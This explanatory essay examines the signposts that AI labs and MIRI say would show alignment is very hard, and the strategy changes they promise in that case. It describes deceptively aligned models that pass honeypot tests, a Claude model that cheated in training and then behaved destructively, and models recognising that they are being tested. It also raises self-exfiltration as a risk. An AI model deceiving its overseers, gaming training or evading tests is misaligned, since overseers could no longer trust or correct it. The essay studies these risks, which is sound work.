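# What AI safety organisations say would show that alignment is very hard, and what they promise to do then

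## What counts as a stated signpost, and which documents state one

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. The companies that build the most capable systems work on it, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind, and so do a number of small nonprofits. A system can fail at alignment without anyone noticing. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the paper that sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a system whose confident answers survive human checking although the system knows them to be wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches skilled people across most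 intellectual work.)

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and informed people disagree widely. Optimists point to how well methods that need relatively little labour and computing power have worked so far. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that people preferred InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to a model 100 times larger without this training. The extra training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train the original model, GPT-3.

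The worried view starts from a weakness OpenAI described in the same post, which is that the method works only where people can judge the answers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. So the disagreement is largely about whether methods that work on systems weaker than their supervisors will keep working when the systems are stronger, and experiments on today's models can't fully settle that. Anthropic warned that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems exist.

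In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI called the alignment of AI much smarter than humans "a tractable machine learning problem" and gave itself four years to solve the core of it. Six months later, Malo Bourgon, the new head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest nonprofits in the field, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Anthropic took no position on how hard alignment is and planned for the whole range from very easy to impossible.

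A group in that middle position has a particular reason to announce in advance what would change its mind. Unlike people who are already sure that alignment is easy or impossible, it builds powerful AI systems partly to find out who is right. By the time it finds out, it will have staff, investors and customers who would prefer to carry on, which will make it easy to decide that the latest bad result wasn't quite bad enough. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists conditions for a pause that a careful person might have written in 2020 (models that seem to deceive, a model that breaks out of containment in a toy example, some degree of independent agency) and argues that models have since met or nearly met them without a pause. Choosing the conditions in hindsight weakens the argument a good deal, but people mostly didn't write theirs down at the time, so nobody can now show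 what the real ones would have been.

Anthropic described its research plans as short-term bets to which it had little attachment, on the grounds that AI keeps surprising the people who study it. A condition written too early may turn out to be the wrong one. That seems a fair reason to keep a research programme flexible, but a weaker reason to leave out the conditions for changing course, since a company that revises a written condition has to do it in public.

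### Signposts and pivots

Military planners call this sort of observation a signpost. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, defines a signpost as an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable an assumption is. Planners who follow the method first list their plan's assumptions. They then pick out the ones that the plan depends on most and that events could plausibly overturn, and choose a signpost to watch for each.

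In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the method with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan depends on good weather. A forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner is a signpost, and the couple should respond by moving indoors or choosing another day. Dewar insists that a signpost requires someone to act.

A signpost is an observation that an AI safety organisation has said, or clearly implied, would show that alignment is very hard. Alignment is very hard if no feasible amount of safety work would make very capable AI safe in time. The pivot is the change of strategy that the organisation promises if the signpost appears. A complete signpost specifies the observation, who judges whether it has occurred, and the pivot that follows.

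Dewar and colleagues say the fundamental challenge of this step is to make sure that the indications are unambiguous and not the result of a deliberate attempt to mislead. An army expects its enemies to deceive it, whereas in alignment the possible deceiver is the system under examination, so a reassuring observation may be worth much less than an alarming one.

They also distinguish a change of plan from hedging actions, the preparations that make the change possible. In Dewar's example, the diner has an unreliable car and arranges today to borrow a neighbour's on Friday if it breaks down. An AI company could promise to stop training its models without first arranging its contracts or finances so that it could stop.

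### Warnings, assumptions and thresholds

Much of what laboratories publish about risk resembles a signpost without being one. General warnings are the most common case. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it wrote that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction, but that warning doesn't specify what OpenAI would need to see before it gave up on its approach. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) comes closer because it sets a condition: nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". But OpenAI attached no test for "robustly" and named nobody to apply one.

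Planning assumptions are harder to tell apart from signposts, because the failure of an assumption would be informative. Shah and colleagues rely on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capability will not make large sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. They need this because they plan to test safety techniques on each generation of systems and catch mistakes before the next. If a single step led from present chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity, they write, they would very likely have missed some major problem. Readers can infer that a sudden jump would be terrible news for the plan. But Shah and colleagues give only reasons for believing the assumption and don't say what they would do if it failed, so it is a signpost only by implication.

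OpenAI's 2022 post lists limitations that work in the same way. One is that the least capable models able to help with alignment research may already be too dangerous to use. OpenAI wrote that it would then not get much help from its own systems, but did not say what it would do about it.

Capability thresholds, by contrast, often have all the parts of a stated signpost but concern what a model can do, not how hard alignment is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a company or regulator worried that AI will spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction. The company or regulator identifies a "tripwire capability" in advance, and if a model reaches it, additional protection is needed. Frontier safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, follow this pattern. They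 are the published rules by which companies tie what a model can do to the safeguards it must have.

A model that crosses such a threshold is dangerous in some people's hands, but it might still be perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what its user intends, even if that user is a terrorist. Conversely, a weak model that reliably schemed against its developers in a way nobody could fix would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, even if it never came near a threshold for weapons. Reaching a threshold is evidence about the difficulty of alignment only when the company finds that nobody can build the safeguard its policy requires.

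### Two drug trials and five questions

An invented example from medicine shows how much the wording matters. Two protocols cover a trial of the same heart drug, with 2,000 patients taking the drug and 2,000 taking a placebo. In one, the manufacturer promises to stop the trial if the drug proves unsafe. In the other, an independent board of doctors counts the deaths every week, and the trial stops once the drug group has had 30 more deaths than the placebo group.

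Suppose that after a year, 90 patients on the drug would have died, against 55 in the comparison group. The board would have ended its trial earlier, when the gap reached 30. The manufacturer with the looser wording has to decide whether 35 extra deaths make the drug "unsafe", and its staff can find honest reasons to keep the trial going. Perhaps the drug group was sicker to begin with, or perhaps another three months of data would settle the matter.

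The stricter protocol has faults of its own. Bad luck could stop a good drug, which is why the board needs a number larger than one or two. And a count of deaths during the trial is useless against a side effect that takes ten years to appear, by which time the drug has been on sale for most of a decade. A careful reader of either protocol would want to know five things, and they are the same things to ask of an AI company's strategy:

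1. What would somebody observe?
2. At what level does the observation count?
3. Who decides that it has occurred?
4. When would it become visible, and would that leave time to act?
5. What action does the organisation promise, and how firmly?

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deploying its models could shift at some point, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. The harms it named included help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and a faster, less safe race. It gave no threshold for the shift and no timing beyond "at some point", and it named no judge, so presumably OpenAI decides. The promise to change its plans is fairly firm, but a significant change could mean anything from a month's delay to the end of public releases. The harms are also mostly about misuse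 and society, so even a clear shift in the balance might reveal little about alignment.

Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*, said that the company would unilaterally withhold further scaling of its models "as needed". This action is much more definite than the one in the 2023 sentence, but "as needed" leaves OpenAI to decide when it is necessary.

### MIRI's challenge of December 2022

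The public demand that laboratories write such things down dates fairly precisely to the start of December 2022, when two senior figures at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their alignment plans. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the challenge in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which began by praising OpenAI for its post that August. Yudkowsky and Soares thought OpenAI's approach, which they summarised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, was wrong, but they still thought it very important that OpenAI had a plan and had published it.

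MIRI argued, much like RAND, that a plan forces a project to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and change the plan as they learn more. It accepted that a laboratory might be vague about the sensitive parts, and it allowed for a branching plan where the laboratory expected to resolve some uncertainty later. A branching plan is in effect a plan with signposts, though MIRI did not ask for levels or judges. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan at all. Soares guessed that individuals inside each company had pieces of a plan, but that neither company had agreed on one. Bensinger admitted that MIRI had not shown the laboratories a draft and might be mistaken.

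The sharpest version of the demand came from a commenter who wanted OpenAI to make its assumptions explicit, publish predictions that could prove them false, and set up a system for checking them and correcting course. The commenter also asked whether OpenAI, while waiting for AI that can help with alignment, would keep building stronger models, hoping each time that the new one would be strong enough. Another commenter asked what MIRI's own plan for solving alignment was. The reply from MIRI's side was that it didn't have one, and that having one mattered most for organisations building AGI.

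Anthropic published its core views three months later, and Google DeepMind's long paper followed in 2025. It is tempting to credit the challenge, but Anthropic gave another reason for its timing, that more people had become aware of AI progress. The main documents, in order of date, are these:

- August 2022: *Our approach to alignment research*. OpenAI describes a plan to build AI that helps with alignment, and lists the plan's limitations.
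- Early 2023: *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI argues for releasing successive models and learning from each.
- March 2023: *Core views on AI safety*. Anthropic describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios and its own role in each.
- July 2023: *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI sets its four-year goal.
- January 2024: *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Bourgon explains why MIRI now puts policy and communications ahead of research.
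- April 2024: MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) restates the change in a few sentences.
- April 2025: *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's assumptions and its defences against misalignment.
- November 2025: *AI progress and recommendations*. OpenAI raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down.
- September 2026: *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

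Smaller research groups tend to be harder to place on such a list. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey from August 2022, sorts them by the problem each is trying to solve. The nonprofit Ought, for instance, was working on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. An agenda like this identifies a problem, and a reader looking for a signpost has to ask what the group would conclude if the problem remained unsolved.

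## Safety techniques that keep failing: Anthropic's pessimistic scenario

In its March 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic called the failure of its work on safer AI "a key indicator that AI safety is insoluble". This is probably the most direct statement in any large laboratory's strategy documents of what would show that alignment is very hard. Anthropic attached no number or date to it, so readers have to work out from the rest of the essay what would count as failure.

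### What Anthropic promised in each scenario

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard it might be to make AI safe. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient and safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback and its own variant, Constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides training and AI systems supply much of the feedback. The remaining risks are misuse, toxic output, the effects of automation, and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic expected its own work to matter less in this scenario and said it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural risks.

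In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but enough focused scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. In what Anthropic calls a "medium-easy" world, researchers can make a lot of progress by repeatedly improving techniques like Constitutional AI. In a "medium-hard" world, the best hope is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network into algorithms that people can understand.

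In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, or dictate its values, so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic promised to collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it suggested instead putting everyone's effort into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

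Anthropic wrote that its role "could" involve a halt, and it meant a collective one, so the essay doesn't commit the company to stop alone. Its rules for its own models came later, in the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic shared the essay on a forum, a reader asked how the company was preparing for a halt. An employee answered that the main aim for most pessimistic scenarios was to recognise that we are in one, and listed research projects that might help, but no preparations for a halt. The employee also said that the staff's collective view was close to an even spread over the possibilities, and called a pessimistic scenario with a probability of about 33% "absolutely terrifying".

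### From failed techniques to an insoluble problem

The signpost depends on Anthropic's two research goals, which were better techniques for making AI safe and better ways of identifying how safe or unsafe a system is. The essay gives the argument in one sentence. Spelled out, it has these steps:

1. Researchers will try a wide range of safety techniques on increasingly capable models.
2. If safety were achievable, at least one of these techniques would work.
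3. Researchers can tell when a technique has failed.
4. So if the techniques keep failing, safety is probably not achievable.
5. Good ways of measuring safety would let Anthropic prove this to others.
6. Governments and companies, once convinced, would prevent the development of dangerous AI.

The range of techniques matters because researchers try the easiest ones first. The employee on the forum quoted a colleague's account that the company started with the dumbest way to solve alignment, prompting (giving the model instructions), then tried the second dumbest, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), and so on. This is a sensible way to do research, but it means that the early failures all involve the easiest methods, which would fail in an intermediate scenario too.

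The weakest step is concluding that alignment is impossible because techniques have failed. A technique can fail because the problem has no solution or because the technique is bad, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows that these are hard to tell apart. Suppose a researcher at first gives the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios equal probability. In the optimistic scenario each new technique has a 20% chance of failing, and in the pessimistic scenario every technique fails. The researcher is less sure about the intermediate scenario, where the chance of failure might be 80% or 95%.

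Bayes' rule weights each scenario by how likely it made the observed failures. If each failure had an 80% chance in the intermediate scenario, then after five failures the weights are 1 for the pessimistic scenario, about 0.33 (0.8 to the fifth power) for the intermediate one, and almost 0 for the optimistic one. The probability of the pessimistic scenario is then 1/1.33, or about 75%.

| Failures in a row | Probability of the pessimistic scenario if techniques fail 80% of the time in the intermediate one | The same, if they fail 95% of the time |
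|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 75% | 56% |
| 10 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% |

So a researcher who thinks that alignment is soluble but extremely hard will expect a long run of failures, and even twenty won't settle whether it can be solved. The calculation also overstates the evidence by assuming that the failures are independent. Most of the techniques that Anthropic listed train a model on somebody's judgement of what it does, and a shared flaw could make them all fail. Ten failures of that kind might be only as much evidence as one or two independent ones.

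People can also disagree about whether something was a failure. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a case in which researchers told a Claude model not to cheat on its training tasks, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated, and then behaved destructively in various other ways. Amodei attributes this to the model coming to see itself as a "bad person". The researchers then asked the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the training environments. This sounds like a failure of technique, because ordinary training accidentally produced broad misalignment, but the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it by changing the instruction. Anthropic's essay gives no rule for deciding whether such a case counts as a failure.

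The signpost also gives no period over which to count failures. A company needs to know whether a solution will come in time, even though no number of failures can prove a problem insoluble, and this depends on when very powerful systems arrive. In 2023 Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%. By January 2026 Amodei thought that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. A technique that fails in 2026 may therefore leave researchers much less time to find another than one that failed in 2023. A usable version of the signpost would take into account how much time remains.

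The last steps, in which Anthropic convinces the world and the world stops, depend on people outside the company. Amodei himself has doubted that anyone can stop. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he described the progress of AI as inexorable and wrote that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. If he is right, Anthropic's warning in the pessimistic scenario would have little effect.

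### When the worst world looks like the best one

A more serious problem for Anthropic's signpost is that, as the company warned, the worst case might at first look like the best one. A deceptively aligned model, which plays along with its tests while its real aims are different, might behave well even in "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave when it appears safe to do so. Anthropic expected that if its work on supervising and training models went well, it would produce models that appear aligned on very hard tests. Such results could mean that we are in a very optimistic scenario or in one of the most pessimistic.

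In the very worst worlds, safety techniques appear to succeed, so nobody observes the failures that are supposed to reveal a pessimistic world. A visible run of failures points to a world where alignment is hard but researchers can still see what is going wrong. That might even be mildly good news compared with a run of apparent successes that nobody can check.

Anthropic can therefore show that its safety techniques are failing only if it can measure the failure. If its measurements don't work, the models look fine whether or not the techniques work, and the company has nothing to report. Anthropic thought that telling the best scenarios from the worst was nearly impossible by most methods and "merely very difficult" with interpretability, which it called a big, risky bet. If interpretability isn't good enough in time, Anthropic will have no reliable sign that it is in one of the worst scenarios.

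Employees offered some ideas for catching deception without it. One is to look for clumsy attempts in smaller models or early in training, since models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. Researchers could might even find traces in the probabilities that a model assigns to words it doesn't write. Another is to supervise a weak model badly on purpose, see whether it becomes misaligned, and study how this changes with the strength of the model and of the supervision. A third is to build "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them.

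All of these assume that what happens in weak models is a guide to what will happen in strong ones. When a reader asked about this, Anthropic replied that abrupt changes in safety properties were very possible but that it tended to expect some continuity. Even the abrupt changes researchers had seen mostly took place over roughly tenfold increases in computing power. The company didn't claim to be confident of this.

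The evidence since then is mixed. Amodei reported that researchers can now identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude, patterns that correspond to concepts a person would recognise, and that Anthropic uses interpretability to audit new models for deception and power-seeking before release. Over the same period, good scores on ordinary behavioural tests have become less trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's checks. When researchers altered another model internally to make it treat a test as real, it became more misaligned. Interpretability found this problem, which is encouraging for that technique.

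### What would count as sufficient evidence

Because signs of a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic wanted everyone to assume that we "still may be" in one until there is sufficient evidence to the contrary. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists.

A company that believes only that it "may be" in a pessimistic scenario can do almost anything, provided it stays concerned about the risk. If it believed it was in one, it would have to stop short of very advanced AI, by Anthropic's own description of that scenario. Anthropic's reason for continuing to build large models was that somebody has to produce compelling evidence if future models turn out to be very dangerous, and it expected this to be possible only with large models. It didn't define "very advanced" or say what evidence would be sufficient.

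By Anthropic's own reasoning, good behaviour on tests can't be enough evidence of safety, because models would behave well on tests in both the best and worst scenarios. Interpretability might be enough, and Anthropic hoped for something like a code review of the whole model that could give strong guarantees of safety. One commenter on the forum thought even this was too weak, because a complex system can fail in surprising ways after release however carefully someone has inspected it. He wanted a theoretical explanation, in advance, of why an alignment method would be safe. That would certainly be sufficient, but nobody has anything like it for any large model, so requiring it would amount to a ban.

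Evan Hubinger of Anthropic makes a more practical suggestion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He expects the strongest evidence that a training method won't cause misalignment to come from trying it first on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Because the researchers built the misalignment, they know how to check whether the training removes it. They would then use the same training on models too capable for anyone to check directly. Researchers can only build the kinds of misalignment they have thought of, which limits the test. Still, a training method could fail it, and the 2023 essay didn't specify a test like that.

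### The portfolio objection

Anthropic called its strategy a portfolio because it spreads its research over easy and hard scenarios. An investor's oil shares lose nothing because she also owns solar shares, but a commenter on the forum pointed out that AI research may not work like this, since the right actions in one scenario can be harmful in another. For example, building ever larger models quickly is fine if alignment is easy, but dangerous if alignment is nearly impossible and deception appears abruptly.

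The employee's defence was that the company could make the most difference in relatively optimistic worlds, where research might raise the chance of things going well from, say, 20% to 30%. The employee also said that simple techniques serve as building blocks and baselines for better ones, and that researchers need them to study the many pessimistic scenarios in which simple techniques appear to work and then fail. The employee admitted that the company's research was in some ways more invested in optimistic scenarios then, and expected the number of projects aimed at pessimistic ones to grow.

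The commenter objected that a company that treats the scenarios as about equally likely can conclude that scaling is good whatever anyone argues, because it can always appeal to a different scenario. Even in the pessimistic scenario, the commenter noted, Anthropic concluded that it should build large models to sound the alarm, without explaining how the alarm would work or acknowledging how close an alarm that comes in time is to one that comes too late. The commenter would have preferred to stop scaling and work out how abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and whether anyone could have predicted them. In 2026, another participant called the failure to do this a sad missed opportunity, because new abilities used to be as clear-cut as multiplying three-digit numbers, whereas the next one will probably be fuzzy and much harder to measure.

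The strength of the objection depends on whether Anthropic speeds anything up. If other companies would build the same systems at the same time anyway, scaling adds little danger in a pessimistic world and the portfolio makes sense. Participants in the thread disagreed about this. One credited Anthropic with not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, even though an earlier release could have brought it investment and attention. Another guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT partly because somebody there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that is true, a laboratory can speed up the race without releasing anything.

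### The objection about incentives

In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak complained that it didn't discuss anyone's incentives. He said the founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and he wanted a long justification of the claim that they wouldn't. He also quoted Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, who thought Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders to be more careful than everyone else once AI became really dangerous.

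Anthropic had already given a partial reply in the essay. It promised to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also promised to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Amodei has since conceded some of the point, writing in 2026 that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that he believed the only solution was legislation.

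Incentives also affect how a company judges whether its safety techniques are failing. Anthropic noted that techniques which make models helpful and honest are often economically valuable, and saw this as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to invest in safety. But customers pay for good behaviour they can see. If a technique produces models that behave well and sell well, the company has a strong reason to record it as a success, even though the technique would look the same in the pessimistic scenario.

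### Where Anthropic's staff have placed the problem since

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, turned the scenarios into a chart that people in the field still argue over. Its levels of difficulty are trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP and impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose answer it can quickly check.) Curves on the chart show how much probability different groups, including Anthropic, give to each level. The comparisons suggest what failure would look like. If alignment is as hard as the Apollo programme, researchers would fail many times with an end in sight, but if it is as hard as P versus NP, the best researchers could fail for decades and still not know whether a solution exists. However, Olah's chart doesn't link any level to an observation, so people can use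 it to state their opinion but not to decide when to change it.

Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the chart to argue that the hard levels are still possible. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. If alignment only requires training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, he puts the difficulty at the trivial or steam-engine level and expects us to succeed. But he thinks an Apollo level of difficulty is still very possible and sees little evidence against it. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, though he says it could be close.

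Hubinger's reason is that current models haven't yet tested the difficult parts. People can still understand what these models do by reading the transcripts, so nobody has had to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors. When models did turn out to be misaligned, their bad intentions mostly appeared in their visible reasoning. He calls this the easy version of the problem.

In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem at 5–10% for misalignment that arises when a model learns to predict text, 10–15% for training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20–25% for heavy training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which rewards a model for gathering resources and power. By late 2025 he had cut the estimate for text prediction to 1–5%, because larger models had shown little sign of that kind of misalignment. He still considered training on long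 tasks the most worrying, and said developers hadn't yet done much of it.

Hubinger shows how a good result changes his estimates, and outsiders can look for a bad one in the long-task training, but he doesn't say what result would move him to the P versus NP level. He came closest in a reply to a commenter, where he called it "totally plausible" that developers will reliably identify that models are misaligned and have no good way to fix them. They could train a model against whatever signal reveals the misalignment, but this might only teach the model to stop producing the signal. His reply describes Anthropic's 2023 signpost, in which techniques fail but measurement still works, much more clearly than the essay did. Hubinger didn't say what the company should do if this happened.

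The commenter Hubinger was replying to had read the same evidence and thought that alignment was proving much easier than expected, because progress has been smooth, mistakes have been survivable and each generation of models can help to supervise the next. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, sides with Hubinger. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026), a critical reply to Hubinger, argues that humanity would probably fail even at that level of difficulty unless governments and developers take the risk of extinction more seriously. If this is right, no signpost about technical difficulty is enough to show whether humanity will succeed, because people could fail at an easy problem by not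 trying hard enough.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the idea that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often tidy theories about them turn out wrong. He still considers misalignment a real risk that is not trivial to address, and thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully. His goal for 2026 was to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that guides its training. By Anthropic's 2023 reasoning, reaching this goal would not distinguish the best scenario from the worst, and Amodei accepts that legitimate concerns would remain.

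Amodei sees a decent chance that much more significant action will eventually be warranted, but says this depends on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" than exists today, and on enough detail about the danger to write rules that address it. This makes the signpost somewhat more definite, since the evidence now has to be specific as well as alarming. It also seems to reverse the default of 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical review, quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that Amodei asks for definitive proof that AI will destroy the world before changing course, when developers ought to show that it won't.

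The complaint is a little unfair, because Amodei was writing about laws that bind people who don't believe in the risk. He said that for Anthropic itself, a credible risk is enough to justify quite significant costs. But the alarm Anthropic promised in its pessimistic scenario was meant for those same skeptics, and in the worst scenarios the strong, specific evidence he now asks for would arrive only once the systems were already very powerful.

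## A sudden jump in capability: the condition in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's plans

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both hope to learn how to align AI by testing their safety techniques on each model and fixing them for the next. This works as long as the next model is similar enough for the lessons to carry over. If capability jumped sharply from one model to the next, the company would face a system unlike any it had tested, and a mistake that would have been survivable a generation earlier might be disastrous.

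A sudden jump in capability would make alignment much harder, because researchers would lose the chance to practise and would have to solve it at the first attempt. It wouldn't show that alignment is impossible, but it is the nearest thing in both companies' plans to a sign that alignment is very hard.

### What Google DeepMind assumes

In Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues devote a section to approximate continuity, the expectation that general AI capabilities "will scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to these inputs. Since they expect to see new capabilities coming, they can prepare for those that might plausibly arrive over the next few rounds of scaling and leave anything stronger for later. For example, they can harden the sealed environments that models run in before any model can copy itself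 out.

They don't need progress to be perfectly smooth. They can cope with surprises on three conditions:

- The surprise is not too large. A model doesn't go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
- Surprises are not too frequent, so the company can afford to deal with each one.
- The surprise is not too general. It affects one narrow skill, and the model's other weaknesses limit what it can do with that skill.

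They write that the less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins must be, and that at the extreme, adequate protection would be impractical for any company. The closest they come to putting a number on a sudden jump is a rise from chance level to above 90% on a task in one round of scaling. They think the most worrying risks would catch them by surprise only if there were a jump of roughly that size.

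Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, praised the company for writing its assumptions down and called this one "scary as all hell". He thought it unclear how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily the plan depends on it. A figure for one task helps somewhat in judging the size of a surprise, but Shah and colleagues give no figure for how many surprises are too many, or for how many skills may improve at once before that counts as general.

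### Inputs and the calendar

The assumption ties capability to inputs and leaves the calendar out. This is deliberate, because Shah and colleagues think that AI may automate AI research and start a runaway loop in which better systems do more research and produce better systems still. They describe the loop with an equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. The ratio of λ to β, which economists call r, is the return on research. If effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort eventually brings r doublings of efficiency.

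If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then effort rises in step with efficiency, and growth keeps accelerating whenever r is above 1. Nobody knows whether r is above 1. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, for computer chess, the field with the best data. The median estimates for four other fields are above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant.

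This example shows how abrupt progress can be while the assumption still holds. Suppose that research effort has doubled every year for a long time, that r has the chess value, and that λ is 1, so that twice the effort makes discoveries twice as fast. Under the equation, each doubling of all the research done so far then multiplies efficiency by about 1.8. In an ordinary year the total doubles once. Then AI agents take over much of the work, and research effort grows a hundredfold in twelve months, or about 1.3% a day.

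| Doubling of total research | Day on which it happens | Days since the previous doubling | Efficiency compared with the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 161 | 161 | 1.8 times |
| Second | 241 | 80 | 3.2 times |
| Third | 306 | 65 | 5.6 times |
| Fourth | 366 | 60 | 10 times |

Efficiency rises tenfold in a year when it would normally have less than doubled, so the company gets four years of progress in one. This looks like a jump when plotted against time, but approximate continuity still fully holds, because each doubling of total research brings the same gain as before.

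The staff who test the models would still fall behind. If a full round of safety tests takes 90 days, they would finish comfortably in an ordinary year. In this scenario, if they began at the start of the year, they would finish 71 days before the first doubling, but they would be late for the second doubling and every one after it.

Shah and colleagues respond that AI must speed up safety research too. If it does, they argue, a jump that is sudden in calendar time would be much less abrupt relative to the amount of thinking done to prepare for it. In the near future, they expect AI to help safety and capabilities research about equally, because both need people to write code, run experiments and build datasets. They find it hard to predict which will gain more in the longer term, when the loop would be running.

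Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the paper's assumptions, discussed the consequences with the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Filan imagined safety milestones arriving every three days, then every day and a half, too fast for any human team. Albanie agreed that the plan would then rely heavily on automated researchers. He said the checks would come closer together, and the system would have to stop if the company couldn't be confident that it was safe to go on. He thought it highly plausible that this would slow progress.

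Albanie's stopping rule applies when safety checks can't keep up, which could happen without a jump in the paper's sense. It is weaker than a published commitment because Albanie, a co-author, explained it in conversation. But it is a real change of plan, and more definite than anything in the paper's section on continuity.

Leaving out calendar time also makes the assumption hard for outsiders to test. They would need to know how much research effort went into each model, and headcount is no longer a good guide to this. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking them in January 2025, and that agents now handle much of the troubleshooting that colleagues used to do. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed human help.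 So effort is growing in a way that only the company can measure. If a model surprises everybody, its developer can say that the inputs must have risen more than people thought.

### The three supports

Shah and colleagues base their case for approximate continuity on the history of technology, the record of AI so far, and the weakness of the arguments that AI will be different in future.

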